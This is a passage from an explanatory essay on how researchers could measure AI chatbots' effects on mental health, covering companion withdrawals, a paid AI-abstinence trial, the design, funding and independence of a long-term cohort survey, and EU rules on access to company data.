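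Model withdrawals and new age limits last longer. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions when a company closed, changed or restricted an AI companion. These included OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 and Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat that November. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for the effects of other news.

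After an average disruption, the odds that software would classify a post as suicidal rose by 11.5%, and the odds for anxiety rose by 10.1%. The 95% interval for suicidal language narrowly includes no change. Most of the disruptions were on the list partly because users had complained about them, so the results are more likely to show an upset reaction. The posts show what people wrote in public and cannot show whether anyone became ill.

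Such results are also hard to interpret because distress after losing a companion is a harm of withdrawal, and it doesn't show whether the person was better or worse off with the companion. Smokers can feel terrible in their first week without cigarettes even though smoking was bad for them. Two weeks of posts are too few to tell whether the companion had been helping or harming the person.

The age limit could support a stronger test. Hospitals know their patients' ages, so researchers could compare self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost access in November 2025, with self-harm among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept it, before and after that date. But only some teenagers used the app, which dilutes any effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hospitals treat 500 in every 100,000 teenagers for self-harm each year, 5% of teenagers used the app, and losing it halved those users' risk.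 The overall rate would fall only to 487.5, and by the formula above, detecting that would take about 4.9 million teenagers in each group. Some under-18s would also have lied about their age or moved to another app.

### Paying people to stop

Where no natural comparison exists, researchers can create one by paying people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Only people willing to abstain for $40 a week could take part, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants.

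The 14-day group's loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the one-day group's, and its members reported seeing more people in person. Some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the finding is not about companion apps. Detecting a loneliness effect this small would normally require about 1,600 people per group. Questioning the same people several times reduces the number needed, but the result is still close to the limit of what the experiment could detect (p = 0.03). Participants also knew they were going without AI, so some may have made an extra effort to be sociable.

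The follow-up suggests that self-reports of AI use may be unreliable. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group said they were using AI considerably less than the other group. But usage data from ChatGPT, which 326 participants shared, showed no clear difference between the groups. The smaller sample explains some of the discrepancy. People may also misjudge their own use, or say what they think the researchers want to hear.

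### A feasible survey

These studies suggest that an equivalent of the tooth survey would follow a fixed group of people for years, including people who do not use AI. Parikh and colleagues sketch a version for depression that would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who have never had a diagnosis, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new depressive episodes. Such a study would also need to record social media use, family circumstances and earlier mental health, because each could affect both chatbot use and depression.

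To detect a rise from 10% to 11% when four in five participants use AI, a survey would need about 45,000 people to stay to the end. If a fifth drop out, the organisers would have to recruit about 56,000. The Baby Tooth Survey had about as many donors, but each had to do much less. The organisers should draw names at random from school or population registers, because an open invitation would attract people who already worry about AI, much as the tooth survey probably attracted families worried about fallout.

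With the participants' consent, software on their phones and computers could log which AI services they used, when and for how long, without recording what they wrote. This would avoid much of the error in self-reports with little loss of privacy. A few thousand volunteers could also donate their chats, which would show what people did during the logged hours. Measuring ambient exposure would require separately asking schools, employers and clinics what AI they use, because students, applicants and patients often don't know.

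The organisers would also have to keep a record of how the chatbots behave, because nobody outside a company can test a model once the company withdraws it. Every month, a small team could send the same few hundred messages to the main chatbots and store the replies. The organisers could then compare a change in people's mood in one year with changes in the chatbots. These monthly records would be the counterpart of the government's monthly milk tests.

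Every team in a survey would have to measure in the same way. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) writes that early cholesterol tests were too inaccurate for researchers to compare populations. The link with heart disease became reliable only after an American government programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. Tempest-Walters wants similar standards for judging the advice that AI gives to professionals. A survey would need such standards for basic categories such as "companionship", which teams currently define differently and detect with different software.

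The organisers should publish their list of outcomes before they see any data. If they test 20 outcomes at 5% significance and AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A short list might include depression, loneliness and a test of reading and reasoning done without AI. It should also include something AI could plausibly improve, such as how well people understand their own medical treatment. The survey would be far too small to study rare illnesses, so researchers would have to rely on national health records for those.

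Finally, the records should last. People who mailed in teeth in 1960 did not expect them to be used to study lead and memory loss, and the most valuable use of an AI survey may also be one its founders did not plan. The raw data matter more than the first team's labels, because better software can relabel old chats later. But keeping raw data conflicts with the safest way to protect privacy, which is to delete everything early. One compromise is to keep names and data in separate institutions and ask participants every few years whether their records may still be kept.

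### Who could run it

A company cannot credibly run such a survey of its own product. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies which profit from releasing a system will look less hard for harms that emerge slowly and are difficult to attribute. They point to aviation, medicines and financial auditing, where outsiders routinely check products or accounts. Such monitoring is still unusual for AI, even in medicine. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

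Auditing is a poor model for the funding, however, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. It would be safer to make AI companies pay a levy into a public fund and give them no say in who receives the money. Government funding is also risky, since many governments now promote AI much as the American government promoted nuclear power and weapons in the 1950s. The St. Louis survey had several funders, none of which tested bombs, but its money ran out in 1970. A survey that needs ten years of data should secure funding for the whole period before it starts.

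The Center for Humane Technology notes that following people's feelings, behaviour and AI use over time takes money and expertise that are hard to find. At $100 per participant per year, an optimistic guess, a survey of 56,000 people would cost $5.6 million a year. Universities in several countries could share the work, while a national statistics office draws the sample and holds the names. Following the Red Book, neither the universities nor the statistics office should be responsible for setting limits on AI.

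### Access to company data

A cohort study does not need the companies' cooperation, but it would be much more useful with it. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers the right to request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study a systemic risk, such as harm to mental health or to minors.

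The right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. A companion app with five million devoted users would not be covered. For now, the law is better suited to studying ambient exposure through social networks' recommendation algorithms. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, which could delay a study until the model is no longer available.

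Parikh and colleagues want governments to go further and require AI companies to share data. Drug companies have to monitor their products after sale, and pollution researchers can use figures that factories must report by law. But AI companies control most of the data needed to study their products.

The main objection is privacy, which is a serious concern for full conversations because a large store of identifiable chats would attract hackers, police and lawyers. But outsiders could run their software inside a company's systems and take away only the totals. OpenAI's own researchers have already worked in much the same way. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes about 36 million automated classifications of more than three million ChatGPT conversations, with no human review of the conversations.

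Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for small ones. A firm with ten employees might struggle to answer researchers' requests, so a law could exempt services below a certain number of users. The threshold should be lower for products aimed at children or at people seeking emotional support, since a small companion app may do more harm per user than a large general-purpose chatbot.

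Even a modest disclosure rule would help a great deal. It could require companies to publish the number of users and hours of use each week by country, age band and model version, leaving out any group small enough to identify someone. It could also require them to announce the exact dates of outages, model changes and new restrictions. Researchers would then have denominators for reported harms and reliable dates for natural experiments. They would still need to survey people who don't use the products, because the companies' data wouldn't cover them.
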